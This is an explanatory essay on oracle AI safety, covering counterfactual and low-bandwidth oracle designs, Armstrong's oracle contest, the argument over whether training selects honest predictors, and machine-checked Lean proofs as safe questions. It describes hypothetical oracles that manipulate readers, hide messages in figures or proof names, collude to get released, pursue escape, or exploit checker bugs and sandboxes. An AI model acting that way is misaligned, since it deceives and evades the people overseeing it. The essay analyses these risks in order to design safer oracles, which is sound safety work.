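The oracle learns only from erased episodes, so people can ask only questions that an automatic system can grade after an erasure. Each question must be about something people can specify fully and later measure, such as a share price in three months. "Will this medical treatment work?" qualifies only if, after an erasure, someone tests the treatment and enters the result into the grading system.

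Within those limits, people can put several questions into one episode and add up the scores, and they can also ask for the most likely of several outcomes together with its probability. If *g* is increasing as well as convex, an honest report on an outcome with probability *o* earns *g*(*o*) on average, so the oracle gets the highest expected score by naming the most likely outcome. With *g*(*o*) = *o*², an honest report earns an average of 0.36 on an outcome with a 60 percent chance and 0.09 on one with a 30 percent chance.

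This design has two drawbacks. First, every erasure leaves somebody without an answer, so operators will want few of them, but the oracle gets feedback only from erasures. If one episode in a hundred ends in an erasure, the oracle needs about 100,000 questions to collect 1,000 graded ones. Second, after an erasure people must not ask another oracle the same question. If the first oracle expects them to, its best forecast includes the effect of the second oracle's answer, which is the influence the design was meant to exclude. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) gives the same warning for a counterfactual oracle built in a different way. One careful team could follow this rule, but it would be much harder for a dozen banks with separate oracles forecasting the same share price, because erasing one forecast leaves eleven in circulation.

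The argument also depends on a grading system that the oracle cannot manipulate. Such a system seems plausible if it only subtracts one number from another, but less so if it has to judge an essay's quality.

### The 26 companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke ran a small experiment to show how a counterfactual forecast differs from an ordinary one. They trained a neural network with a single hidden layer of 128 units to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. The network's only input is the company's identity. If nobody reads the forecast, company *i* makes a profit of 26 − *i*, so the base profits run from 25 down to 0. If people read it, investors and customers react, and the profit becomes 70 percent of the base figure plus 60 percent of the forecast.

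Consider the company with a base profit of 6. A well-trained network forecasts 6, and in an erasure this is exactly right. But if people read the forecast, the actual profit is

0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8.

Publishing 7.8 instead would not help, because the profit would then rise to 8.88. A forecast *x* comes true only if *x* = 4.2 + 0.6*x*, which gives 10.5.

The researchers plotted the network's squared error during training. It fell to zero for forecasts that nobody read, but not for published forecasts, however long training lasted. Under the researchers' rule, a published forecast is too low by 30 percent of the base profit, so the squared error for published forecasts should settle at an average of about 19 across the 26 companies.

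The experiment illustrates the arithmetic but does not test safety, since a network this simple could not manipulate anyone and the researchers wrote the rule for how the market reacts. It does show that the asker gives up a forecast of the real outcome. Someone who knows the 70 and 60 percent rule can convert a forecast of 6 into the real figure, but nobody knows the corresponding rule for an actual market. How much this matters depends on the question. A town that asks about next week's flood wants to know what will happen if nobody acts, which is what the counterfactual forecast describes. The same kind of forecast would give the wrong number to an investor who wants to know what a share will actually be worth next month.

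### A short list of permitted answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, lets people read every answer but limits what the answers can be. The operators write a list *L* beforehand, including only answers they are confident are safe. In the most extreme version the list is "yes" and "no". For more general questions, the operators can estimate the length of the shortest message that could do harm and allow only shorter messages. Even if some answer would get the oracle released, the oracle cannot give it unless it is on the list.

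The oracle must also optimize only the reward for its current answer. Otherwise it could spread a harmful message over many harmless-looking answers. Someone who asks one question a day and gets a five-bit answer each time receives 1,825 bits in a year, enough for a message of about 228 characters.

The list and the reward together define the question. If *L* is a list of companies and the operators want to know whose shares will do best next week, they can use the reward

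*R*(*o*) = (|*L*| − *r*(*o*)) / (|*L*| − 1),

where |*L*| is the number of companies and *r*(*o*) is the rank that the chosen company turns out to have. The best performer earns 1 and the worst earns 0. People can also do the grading themselves, and this opens up vaguer questions. To find out which research project on a list is most promising, they can fund the one the oracle picks along with another chosen at random, and reward the oracle according to how much better its choice did in their opinion.

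Because people read the answer, it can still affect what happens. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommended questions that are "top answer preserving". If ∅ is a blank answer, the condition is

argmax<sub>*o*′ ∈ *L*</sub> E(*R*(*o*′) | *o* = ∅) = argmax<sub>*o*′ ∈ *L*</sub> E(*R*(*o*′)),

where "argmax" means the answer that gives the highest value. The left side is the answer that would have scored best if the oracle had said nothing, and the right side is the answer that scores best once people have read it. The condition is that these are the same, so that publishing an answer does not change which answer is best.

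Suppose three shares would rise by 5, 3 and 1 percent without a forecast. If a recommendation adds 1 point to a share's rise, only the first share can rise the most, and the question is top answer preserving. If it adds 3 points, recommending the second share lifts it to 6 percent, ahead of the first. Recommending either of these two shares would make it rise the most, so the oracle can decide which one does. Armstrong and O'Rourke wrote that the worst questions for this design are those where the oracle can make an unlikely outcome likely just by naming it.

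This condition is harder to check than the one for the counterfactual oracle. Anyone can see whether a question comes with an automatic grading procedure. But the operator can tell whether a question is top answer preserving only by predicting how readers will react to every answer on the list, and a poor prediction might let an unsafe question through.

Answers that are safe individually may also be dangerous together. Suppose operators trust any message of up to five bits, which allows 32 answers, but have a question with 1,024 possible answers, which takes ten bits. They might ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. They have checked the 32 answers each oracle can give, but not the 1,024 combinations. Each oracle could supply half of a message that persuades its readers to release both, because the oracles would get far more reward from release than from a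 correct answer.

The operators can keep the two oracles from working together if they check the first half, reward the first oracle and shut it down before they start the second. They cannot do this if they need to see the second half to tell whether the first is right. So the best questions for this design break into small parts that people can check one by one.

Both designs mainly address oracles that stand to gain from influencing their readers. They offer much less protection against careless or unlucky questions. A counterfactual oracle asked to predict next year's most popular engineering design could return Wentworth's fusion generator, and the grading system would give it full marks without checking whether the design could be turned into a bomb. A low-bandwidth oracle can likewise pick a dangerous project if whoever wrote the list missed the danger.

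### The contest for good questions

In 2019 Armstrong ran a contest to find out how much useful work people could get from oracles under these restrictions. His announcement, *Contest*, offered $350 for the best question to ask each kind of oracle and $300 for other interesting ideas. Entrants had to name the design, state the episode's length and explain how to calculate the oracle's reward by the end of it. They could generally use only one oracle, once, on a given problem. Shortly before the 31 August deadline, Armstrong remarked that some entrants clearly had not understood the designs, and reminded them that every question needed an automated way of checking the answer.

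Armstrong gave the example of a funder with a million possible AI safety projects. The funder cannot simply ask a counterfactual oracle which is best, since after an erasure there would be no result to grade its answer against. But the funder can promise that if an erasure happens, they will choose two teams at random, fund both for a year and compare the results. The oracle can then name the team it expects to beat the others most consistently.

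*Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* followed in June 2020. Dai won the prize for the counterfactual oracle with several ideas for getting human work early. In one, the oracle predicts the best posts that will appear on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, during some future period. When its prediction is erased, people write their posts as usual and a program scores how closely the oracle's versions resemble them. Otherwise, researchers can read the predicted posts straight away. Dai thought this fairly safe because the posts would be like those the researchers would have written themselves. One commenter asked what would happen if another AI would have written some of the posts to manipulate people, and Dai suggested using a private forum inside a research team. Dai also saw that an answer might attack the scoring program.

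A similar entry proposed asking the oracle to predict next year's newspapers so that people could prepare for disasters. But if a disaster destroyed the oracle or its grading system, the prediction would never be graded, so the predicted papers could be falsely reassuring.

Another of Dai's entries shows how little a question's form limits how its answer can be used. The oracle predicts what a committee of people would recommend doing next, and the operators follow the recommendation. The committee may recommend asking the oracle about the consequences of various plans and then acting on the best one. Each question has the permitted form and a machine can grade each answer, but the whole system is a superhuman agent that acts in the world, as Dai intended.

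Dai shared the low-bandwidth prize with a commenter called William_S, who proposed giving the oracle a plan for building a safe AI and a list of possible lines of criticism. The oracle picks one, people spend some time on it and on another chosen at random, and they reward the oracle if its choice proves more useful. Dai's winning idea was to ask where to find evidence of the most serious crime that somebody is committing or planning. The possible answers are places on Earth combined with places to look, such as a basement or a browser history. Squares ten metres on a side would divide the Earth's land into about 1.5 trillion locations, so naming one takes roughly 40 bits, compared with the five bits in Armstrong and O'Rourke's example. Even a list of harmless-looking answers can therefore let a capable oracle send a lot of information.

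Armstrong gave $150 to the commenter who had found the bucket chain, the relay of messages backwards from a future hostile AI. The discussion also produced a possible precaution, in which everyone stops using oracles for *N* days whenever an oracle that looks *N* days ahead has an erasure, and a kind of insurance compensates the oracles' clients. This would prevent a relay, though a hostile AI could still send a message back over a single step. The commenter concluded that oracles able to give long answers should not be used at all, which Dai thought too categorical.

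### Using the oracle for iterated amplification

Evan Hubinger won $50 for an entry that used a counterfactual oracle to carry out iterated amplification, Christiano's scheme for training an AI on the answers of a human who can consult that same AI. A person asks the oracle, *M*, a question *Q*. After an erasure, a human answers *Q* without seeing the oracle's answer, but may put other subquestions to the oracle. A program then measures the distance *d* between the two answers, and the oracle's loss is

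*L* = *d*(*H*(*Q* | *M*), *M*(*Q*)),

where *H*(*Q* | *M*) is the answer of the human with the oracle's help. A smaller loss means a better reward, so the oracle does best by predicting what the helped human would say.

Dai pointed out that the human reads the oracle's answers to the subquestions while working out the answer used to grade the oracle on the main question. The oracle might therefore shape those answers to make the human's final answer easier to predict. Christiano replied that this should not happen if the oracle answers each question only to do well on that question. If it also tries to do well on other questions, he said, there is a problem even without subquestions, because it could use one answer to get an easier question next time. Another commenter described an extreme case in which the oracle answers every question with a persuasive argument for giving that same argument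 as the answer. If the human is convinced and repeats it, the two answers match perfectly.

Hubinger suggested giving a reward only when an erasure also happens for every subquestion. If each erasure has a one in a hundred chance, erasures would happen for a main question and all ten of its subquestions about once in 10²² attempts. Dai pointed out the worse problem that if nobody reads any of the oracle's subanswers, humans have to do the entire tree of work by hand, which amplification is supposed to avoid.

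Hubinger then tried making the questions compete by subtracting from each one's loss the average loss on the others, so that the oracle could not gain by making all of them easier. But he saw that the subtracted average does not depend on the answer being graded. Gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks, adjusts a model according to how its answer affects the loss, so the subtraction would have no effect. Training would still not distinguish a model that optimizes for one question from a model that optimizes for all of them.

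### What training selects

Armstrong gave Christiano $50 for his critique of Hubinger's entry. In the same exchange with Dai, Christiano raised a wider objection, that researchers should "reason from selection" instead of from incentives. The incentive argument for the counterfactual oracle is that manipulation earns no reward, so an oracle trying to get reward will not manipulate. Christiano wanted an argument that a model with the desired property exists and that training will find it.

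Two different models could come out of the same training. One has the goal of forecasting accurately. The other has a different goal, perhaps to escape, and forecasts accurately because its builders would otherwise replace it. Both get the same score in every erased episode, so the scores give the builders no reason to prefer the honest one. If the second model finds an answer that would persuade its readers to release it, the prospect of zero reward won't deter it, because reward was never its goal. Armstrong and O'Rourke's mathematics correctly describes an oracle that maximizes *R*, but it is doubtful that training with *R* would produce one.

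Hubinger had admitted this about his own entry. He expected that if a trained model pursued a goal at all, the goal would usually extend beyond the erased episodes. One model might pursue only its own reward and another might give equal weight to the rewards of its copies, and tests on ordinary questions could hardly distinguish them. The low-bandwidth design has the same weakness, since its safety over many questions depends on the oracle's goal being limited to the present one. When Dai asked whether this was an objection to the whole contest, Christiano said it was an objection to reasoning from incentives.

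Random erasure can still do some of the selecting. The post *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* treats an erasure as a decision to train on the current episode. It connects the design to Christiano's earlier idea of "counterfactual oversight", in which people label a random sample of cases after the learner has handled them. If the learner cannot predict which cases people will label, it cannot behave noticeably differently in those cases than in the rest.

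This does rule out some bad models. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* points out that an oracle could learn to predict either the actual world or a world without its forecast. In the company experiment, an oracle that allowed for its readers' reactions would forecast 10.5 for the company with a base profit of 6. Whenever the forecast was erased, it would be wrong by 4.5, so training would correct the oracle. But the harm depends on what readers do after reading a forecast, which the guarantee doesn't cover. An oracle that gives accurate figures and hides a message in the last few digits writes the same thing whether or not its forecast is erased, and training removes the message only if it makes the figures noticeably less accurate.

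Christiano doubted that erasures were necessary. In ordinary practice, people collect data and then look for the model that would have predicted it best. This process can settle on self-confirming forecasts, but he did not see why that was bad in itself. He worried about powerful optimization working against people. In his view, a self-confirming forecast is dangerous mainly when something in the system chooses among such forecasts for a purpose.

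More recently, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, have tried to supply an argument about selection. Their "Scientist AI" has a predictor that learns from a fixed collection of data. The effects of its published forecasts never enter its training, either as a reward or as a reason to keep one version over another. They then consider all the predictors that training might produce and bound the chance of a dangerous one:

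P(dangerous) ≤ *C* · *R*<sub>shell</sub>.

Here *R*<sub>shell</sub> is the largest share of predictors that are dangerous at any level of training error, before training favours some predictors over others, and *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If the share is one in a million and training can multiply it by at most 100, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor is at most 1 in 10,000.

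Those two figures are illustrative. Bengio and colleagues argue that both quantities should be small, because serious harm would take many coordinated errors and no training signal encourages them. They have not measured either in a real system. Their result also doesn't cover misuse or harm from honest mistakes, so it would not prevent the fusion scenario.

### Later work on forecasts that change their outcomes

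Outside AI safety, statisticians study the same feedback under the name "performative prediction". According to *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, they aim to find methods that produce models that do well on the data those models bring about. A bank that uses a credit model, for example, wants it to stay accurate after borrowers have reacted to it. Armstrong and O'Rourke instead aimed to stop the oracle from gaining by its influence, even if its forecasts would then be wrong once people read them.

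People do adapt to forecasts, even poor ones. In an experiment in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), 201 people made the same kind of choice five times and learned after each round what an AI had predicted they would do. The AI's method of prediction never changed, but its accuracy rose from 50.7 to 59.2 percent because the participants' behaviour moved towards the predictions. Rewarding the AI for accuracy would therefore have rewarded it for changing people's behaviour. Grading an oracle only on answers that nobody has read would prevent that.

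Another way to reduce the influence is to ask what will happen under each possible response. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) uses the example of Covid-19. Suppose that officials order social distancing whenever a forecast gives many infections a probability above 50%, and that distancing always works. Then a forecast of many infections leads to few, and a forecast of few leads to many, so neither forecast would be right. Officials could instead be given two forecasts, one of many infections without distancing and one of few infections with it. Both can still be correct after officials read them and order distancing.

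Conditional forecasts can give a predictor a new reason to mislead. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, discusses an example by Othman and Sandholm in which a decision-maker chooses between two actions, one with a 50 percent chance of a good outcome and the other with a 25 percent chance. The predictor's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the outcome that follows the chosen action. If the predictor is honest, the decision-maker picks the better action and the predictor's average score is about −0.69. If it claims that the better action has only a 20 percent chance, the decision-maker picks the worse one, whose outcome is easier to predict, and the predictor's average score rises to about −0.56.

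Hudson proposes using at least two predictors and subtracting the others' average score from each one's own. No predictor then gains by steering the decision-maker towards a more predictable outcome, because doing so raises all the scores equally. Hudson proved that when the predictors all know the true probabilities, and the decision-maker goes by the most favourable forecast for each action, the decision-maker chooses the best action in every stable outcome. In a toy environment, models trained this way did not learn to manipulate, and the method removed manipulation that other models had already learned.

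Hudson also lists ways a predictor might start steering events even if nobody trains it to. It might search over possible forecasts for the one with the best expected score, or learn from old records and then generalize badly once it can influence events. Developers might keep whichever version performs best in use, which would favour one that steers. The zero-sum score addresses the first of these most directly, but the other two depend on what models developers end up with, which was Christiano's concern.

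Bengio and colleagues also address the choice among several self-confirming forecasts, a danger that an earlier paper on the Scientist AI, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), had noted. They would leave the choice to separate software that follows written, auditable rules. If no forecast would come true, the software would pick one that comes close.

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects to counterfactual questions altogether. People who consult an oracle intend to read its answer, so a forecast for the case in which they never learn it describes a situation they won't be in. Heitzig's example is a founder who asks how likely her startup is to succeed. Answers of 10, 80 and 90 percent would each come true if announced, so an oracle that picks one makes a decision about her company that she didn't ask it to make. Heitzig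 therefore has the oracle report a set of values, determined by a rule that leaves it no choice. The set must contain exactly the results that could follow if readers acted on the whole set or on any part of it, and the oracle reports the smallest such set.

If the oracle reports intervals, then in simple cases the rule gives a range from what would happen without a forecast to the self-confirming value that people would reach by asking again and again. Simple cases are those where a higher forecast never lowers the result and announcing a range has no more extreme an effect than announcing the values in it. For Armstrong and O'Rourke's company with a base profit of 6, the range is 6 to 10.5. It contains the counterfactual forecast of 6, the profit of 7.8 that follows when people read that forecast, and 10.5, the only forecast that would come true.

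The startup case is harder. Heitzig supposes that it has a 40 percent chance of success without any forecast. With repeated questions, the forecast would drift down to 10 percent and never reach 80 or 90. The smallest set therefore leaves out both higher values. Heitzig also offers a rule that includes every self-confirming value. It gives the founder a range from 10 to 90 percent, which favors none of those values but tells her very little. Heitzig leaves open which rule is better, so whoever builds the oracle still has to decide whether the founder's forecast includes the higher values.

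## Mathematical questions whose answers a machine can check

The counterfactual oracle needs an automatic grader that it cannot manipulate, and the best candidate is a program that checks mathematical proofs. A person can write a theorem in a formal language, send it to the oracle and run a small program that accepts or rejects the proof that comes back. If the program accepts the proof, the theorem is true, whatever the oracle was trying to do. Requests to prove formally stated theorems are probably the most promising kind of question that people have proposed as safe.

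*Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (Sarma and Hay, 2017) suggests mathematics as a practical place to begin work on oracles. It considers "domain-specific oracles", components that a larger AI consults on one subject. Its main example is the computer algebra system, a program such as Mathematica that solves equations and simplifies formulas.

These programs make mistakes in special cases. For the integral of *x*ⁿ, a system in Sarma and Hay's paper returned *x*ⁿ⁺¹/(*n* + 1). That formula is undefined when *n* is −1, and the correct integral in that case is ln *x*. Another system simplified a fraction before solving an equation, and so gave *x* = 1 as the solution even though the equation is undefined there. A physicist would usually notice such errors, but Sarma and Hay worried that a more general AI could exploit such flaws to give its user answers that are hard to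 verify, as part of a plan that the user does not see.

Theorem provers are stricter, because they build everything from fixed axioms, but they were laborious to use and weak at algebra. In one of Sarma and Hay's examples, the theorem prover Isabelle and the algebra system Maple could together prove that *n*⁵ ≤ 5ⁿ for every whole number *n* from 5 upward, though neither could alone. Isabelle set up the induction. The two sides are equal at *n* = 5, and each time *n* goes up by one, the right side becomes five times as large, while the left side grows by a factor of at most (6/5)⁵, or about 2.5. Maple multiplied out (*x* + 1)⁵. The combined proof relies on Maple for that step, so Sarma and Hay suggested flagging such steps as less certain. They also pointed out that checking a finished proof usually takes a computer far less work than finding one.

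### What a proof checker does

Lean, now the most prominent of these systems, is a programming language that people can also use to write mathematics. A theorem in Lean is a precise expression. A proof is a chain of steps from axioms, definitions and earlier theorems, and a small program called the kernel works out what each step establishes. The kernel accepts the proof only if the chain ends in exactly the expression that the asker wrote. It doesn't assess whether an argument is plausible or elegant, so being persuasive doesn't help an oracle get a proof accepted.

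Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* explains that a proof for human readers skips many obvious steps, while a proof written in Lean must include them all. The Lean proof also has to start from the small part of mathematics that people have already put into formal language.

An asker who distrusts the oracle can still check its Lean proof for missing steps and added axioms. Lean lets an author write "sorry" as a placeholder for a missing step or add new axioms, so an oracle could "prove" anything by declaring it an axiom. Lean can list every axiom behind a proof, which exposes both tricks. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that the company's proof of the theorem uses only Lean's three standard axioms and contains no placeholders.

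The kernel might also have a bug. A human mathematician would run into one only by accident, but a superhuman oracle might search for one. A second checker written by someone else makes such a bug harder to exploit, since both checkers would have to accept the same false proof. In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude proved that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the statement that P ≠ NP. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* describes such a second check, with a program called nanoda.

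### Machine-checked proofs in 2026

When Sarma and Hay wrote, the main obstacle was the effort of writing formal proofs, and they expected progress over decades. People had expected the formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem to take years, but Claude finished it in 11 days in August 2026, proving 30,300 smaller theorems in the process.

By then AI systems were also settling open problems. OpenAI published ten results, with Lean proofs, on problems that had seen no progress for at least a decade, and put the cost of each at under $2,000. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, pointed out that OpenAI had not reported how many other problems it had spent that much on without success. Quanta Magazine reported that in September 10,000 OpenAI agents resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and that this proof was also checked in Lean. In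 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. It runs to 17 million lines of Lean, which would take about 590 days to read at a line a second for eight hours a day, but nobody has to read them all because Lean's kernel checks the proof.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

One of these results shows what an asker gets from a checked proof. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any setting of *n* on-off switches meets every condition on a list, where each condition involves three of the switches. Trying all the settings takes 2ⁿ attempts, about a thousand for 10 switches and a million for 20.

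Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999 that no algorithm escapes this kind of growth. Their Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow states it in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), is that there is a constant *c* > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2<sup>*cn*</sup>. Even if *c* were only 0.1, every ten additional switches would double the time. Researchers used ETH to show that hundreds of other problems are hard.

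On October 26, 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a refutation. Their algorithms even count the settings that work, in time

2<sup>*O*(*n* · log log *n* / √log *n*)</sup>,

apart from a factor that matters much less. The fraction log log *n* / √log *n* shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so the exponent eventually drops below *cn* for any *c*, however small. It shrinks very slowly. With logarithms to base 2, and ignoring the constant hidden in the *O*, the fraction is 1 for 2¹⁶ switches (about 65,000), 3/4 for 2⁶⁴ and 1/2 for 2²⁵⁶.

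According to a statement in Anthropic's *A 2<sup>o(n)</sup> Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on October 16, with 14 million tokens of output (a token is a word or part of one) and "no human input". Researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. The statement doesn't give the prompt, but Impagliazzo and Paturi had done the hard part of asking 27 years earlier by stating the hypothesis precisely. The website that hosts the paper labels the text as mainly AI-generated and rates human understanding of it as "some parts".

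OpenAI's model found its algorithm on the same day, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026). Its first write-up was unreadable, and a team spent ten days rewriting it.

Both companies formalized their results in Lean. Anthropic's file proves the main theorem of its paper, while OpenAI's proves a slightly weaker one, with (log log *n*)² in place of log log *n*. By the same rough estimate, the fraction in the weaker theorem falls below 1 only when there are more than 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ switches. The fraction still tends to zero, so the weaker theorem also refutes ETH.

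### Whether the theorem is the one the asker meant

The difference between OpenAI's two bounds was harmless, and OpenAI's notes on the Lean file mention it. But Lean's kernel would also have accepted the file if the difference had mattered, because it only checks the proof against the formal statement. Somebody still has to check that the statement matches what the asker wanted to know.

People can easily misstate a question when they write it formally. Suppose someone wants a proof that there are infinitely many twin primes, pairs such as 11 and 13 that differ by two. They write that for every *n* there are two different primes *p* and *q*, both above *n*, with *q* − *p* ≤ 2. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0, so *p* = 13 and *q* = 7 meet the condition, as does any other pair with the larger prime first. An oracle can prove this statement in a few lines,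 because there are infinitely many primes. The proof would be correct, but it wouldn't show that there are infinitely many twin primes.

Experts can also disagree about the right statement. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) distinguishes two versions of ETH. The original is false if for each *c* some algorithm runs in time 2<sup>*cn*</sup>, even if every *c* needs a different algorithm and there is no general recipe for finding them. Refuting the "uniform" version requires a single algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than *n*. The October algorithms refute both. If they had refuted only the original, someone who had the uniform version in mind might have received a valid proof of the wrong statement.

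Both Lean files measure time in steps on a theoretical machine, whereas the papers state their bounds for a model closer to an ordinary computer. Carlos Toledo, an independent programmer, noticed that nobody had formalized the conversion from one to the other. In early November he reported checks that closed this gap for both companies' proofs.

Anthropic kept the file with the formal statement short so that a person could read it and easily make the remaining comparison. Its documents acknowledge that AI models, "not a mechanical check", compared the Lean proof with the printed one. Stefan Szeider of TU Wien read OpenAI's file himself and reports in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it correctly states the intended result, with the weaker bound.

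Understanding the formal statement takes much less work than checking the proof. For a theorem about 3-SAT, a reader has to understand about a page of definitions and can ignore the proof. An asker who also lets the oracle write the formal statement, and doesn't read it, is trusting the oracle again.

### What happens during the search

In Dai's story, the harm begins while the oracle is looking for an answer. A proof checker can't prevent that harm because it runs only once there is an answer to check.

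Two runs of a system could produce identical proof files even if one only thinks about mathematics and the other first breaks into a neighbouring computer for more processing power. The kernel would accept both files, and a reward for accepted proofs would be the same for both runs. The second run is not so far-fetched, because mathematical search can now involve running many commands on a computer. Before the proof of November, an Anthropic employee with no mathematical training asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis, and the model tried 650 ideas without success. On a second request, it coordinated about 60 copies of itself for a day and a half, and they ran 2,400 commands on the computer's operating system. Anthropic reports that this produced a new lower bound, which was not the result the employee had asked for.

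Builders can confine the search with controls that Sarma and Hay list, including physical isolation and resetting the oracle after every question. But these controls do not depend on the question, and they must withstand the system's skill at getting around them. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has warned that AI models are already superhuman at breaking into and out of computer systems (Fortune, 2026). He also wrote that one of the main methods AI companies use to check whether models are following their users' intentions is becoming less effective.

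Checking an AI's Lean files also needs care, because Lean is a programming language and malicious Lean code can run any command on the computer that opens it. For this reason, a mathematician whose account appears on the link blog skybrian ran an AI's files in a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the computer.

Someone asking for a proof can supply everything the oracle needs, which is not true of most questions in this report. A forecaster might need news and a chemist might need a laboratory, but a system searching for a proof needs only the statement, the library of known theorems and computing power. People could run it in isolation and lose little. That makes the system easier to contain, but it offers no protection if the system finds a way out.

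### What a reader takes from the proof

People could also avoid seeing the proof. The oracle would send it to a checker on a sealed computer, and the asker would read only "accepted" or "rejected", the fewest possible answers for a low-bandwidth oracle. The oracle could still send up to a thousand bits over a thousand questions by choosing which theorems to prove. But the checker would accept a proof only if the theorem was true, which limits how the oracle could use those bits.

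A full proof leaves much more room for a hidden message, because the oracle could put one in the names it gives to the intermediate results. People could rename everything automatically before reading the proof, but the order and choice of steps could still carry some hidden information.

Most people who ask for a proof want more than the verdict the sealed version gives them. In an interview in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret*, Impagliazzo said he would rather a human had refuted ETH, because people who solve a problem share the thinking that led them there, and this "is often more valuable than the solution itself". In Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, the mathematician Blumberg asks how much anyone would care about a stone tablet that announced only that cancer can be cured. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers, accepts the Riemann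 proof but says in WFTV's *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* that he doesn't yet understand it. One of OpenAI's ten results extends a theorem of Henry Yuen's. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen presumed the new proof correct because it had a Lean version, but expected to need time to digest it.

So people will usually ask the oracle next why the result is true, and the kernel cannot check its answer. The mathematician who used the sandbox had asked two AI models to write an exposition of a topic from some classic papers. A team with a formalization tool then found a counterexample to one of its claims. That was an honest mathematical error, which formal tools could catch. But if the oracle's explanation also covers what the result means for computer security, or which problem to work on next, the oracle has the same opportunities to influence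 people as it does when giving any other advice.

Human experts can supply the explanation instead. Within days of the ETH announcements, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted proofs that aimed for simplicity over the best bound, and Fortnow told his readers to start with O'Donnell's. According to Cook (2026), *An elementary refutation of ETH* gave a still simpler proof by late November. This works while people can follow the oracle's mathematics, which they may not always be able to do.

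### What follows from a true answer

A correct proof of exactly what the asker intended can still do damage, because people act on it. The refutation of ETH turned out to do relatively little. By Anthropic's count, more than 800 papers assume ETH or something stronger, and they all lost a premise. But *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine et al., 2026) shows that most of their conclusions still hold almost unchanged under an older assumption, the Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH) from 1990. SH rules out algorithms that run in time 2<sup>*L*<sup>1−ε</sup></sup> on formulas of length *L*, for any fixed ε > 0, and the new algorithms are too slow to contradict it.

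The method carries the hardness of 3-SAT over to other problems. Suppose a quick translation turns a 3-SAT formula of size *s* into a planar puzzle (one that fits on a flat sheet without crossings) of size *s*². An algorithm that solved planar puzzles of size *L* in time 2<sup>*L*<sup>1/2−ε</sup></sup> would then solve the formula in time 2<sup>*s*<sup>1−2ε</sup></sup>, contradicting the Satisfiability Hypothesis. ETH gives a lower bound with an exponent proportional to √*L*, which is only slightly stronger.

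Nobody gained a faster way to solve real instances either. Szeider worked out from OpenAI's parameters that the algorithm with the best bound is just an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store.

The question did not guarantee this, because the asker's formal statement would have been the same if the answer had been a refutation that came with a practical algorithm. Programmers can write the search for a secret encryption key as a 3-SAT formula, so such an algorithm would have threatened much of the world's encryption.

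The HAWK case came closer to real harm. HAWK was a candidate US standard for digital signatures, which let a computer confirm, for instance, that a software update comes from its maker. It was designed to withstand quantum computers and had survived two years of expert review. On July 28, 2026, in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. The model needed 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing. Willison quotes a line from one of the prompts, "we are not looking for low hanging fruit". The designers withdrew HAWK the next day, according to PostQuantum.com, a website on quantum-resistant cryptography.

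Halving a key's strength cuts the work of breaking it by far more than half. A strength of 128 bits means about 2¹²⁸ attempts, which would take a machine making a trillion attempts a second around ten billion billion years. At 64 bits, the same machine needs about seven months.

In HAWK's case, asking the question seems to have done good. Nobody was using HAWK yet, so the attack put no one's signatures at risk, and the designers could drop the scheme in a day. If the flaw had been found ten years after adoption, engineers would have had to replace HAWK in every device that relied on it while attackers were already exploiting the flaw. Reviewing a candidate standard means trying to break it, and the model did that better than two years of review had.

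The reply depends on facts about HAWK that are unrelated to whether anyone could check the answer. If the model had found the same flaw in a signature scheme that banks and phone makers already used, the researcher would have had a working attack until the scheme was replaced, and would have had to keep it from leaking. An attack is also unusually easy to verify, since anyone can test it by running it, and this makes it more valuable to a thief. Defenders can argue that they should look first because attackers will soon have equally good models. That argument is strong if the attackers are close behind, but weaker if a single careful group is years ahead, since its own question may then be what reveals the flaw.

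A rule could cover part of this, for example by allowing attacks only on schemes that nobody relies on yet. It would be harder to apply to abstract mathematics. There is no product or victim named in "Find a faster way to factor whole numbers", but the security of RSA, a widely used encryption method, depends on factoring being hard.

### How many questions have this form

Engineers can also ask formal questions, such as whether a program or a chip design provably meets its specification. Sarma and Hay noted that industry rarely sought such proofs, because they were often harder to produce than the software itself. AI has made formal proofs much easier to produce, so this use should grow. A proof guarantees only what the specification covers, so a program that provably sorts a list of customers might also send the list to a stranger if the specification doesn't rule that out.

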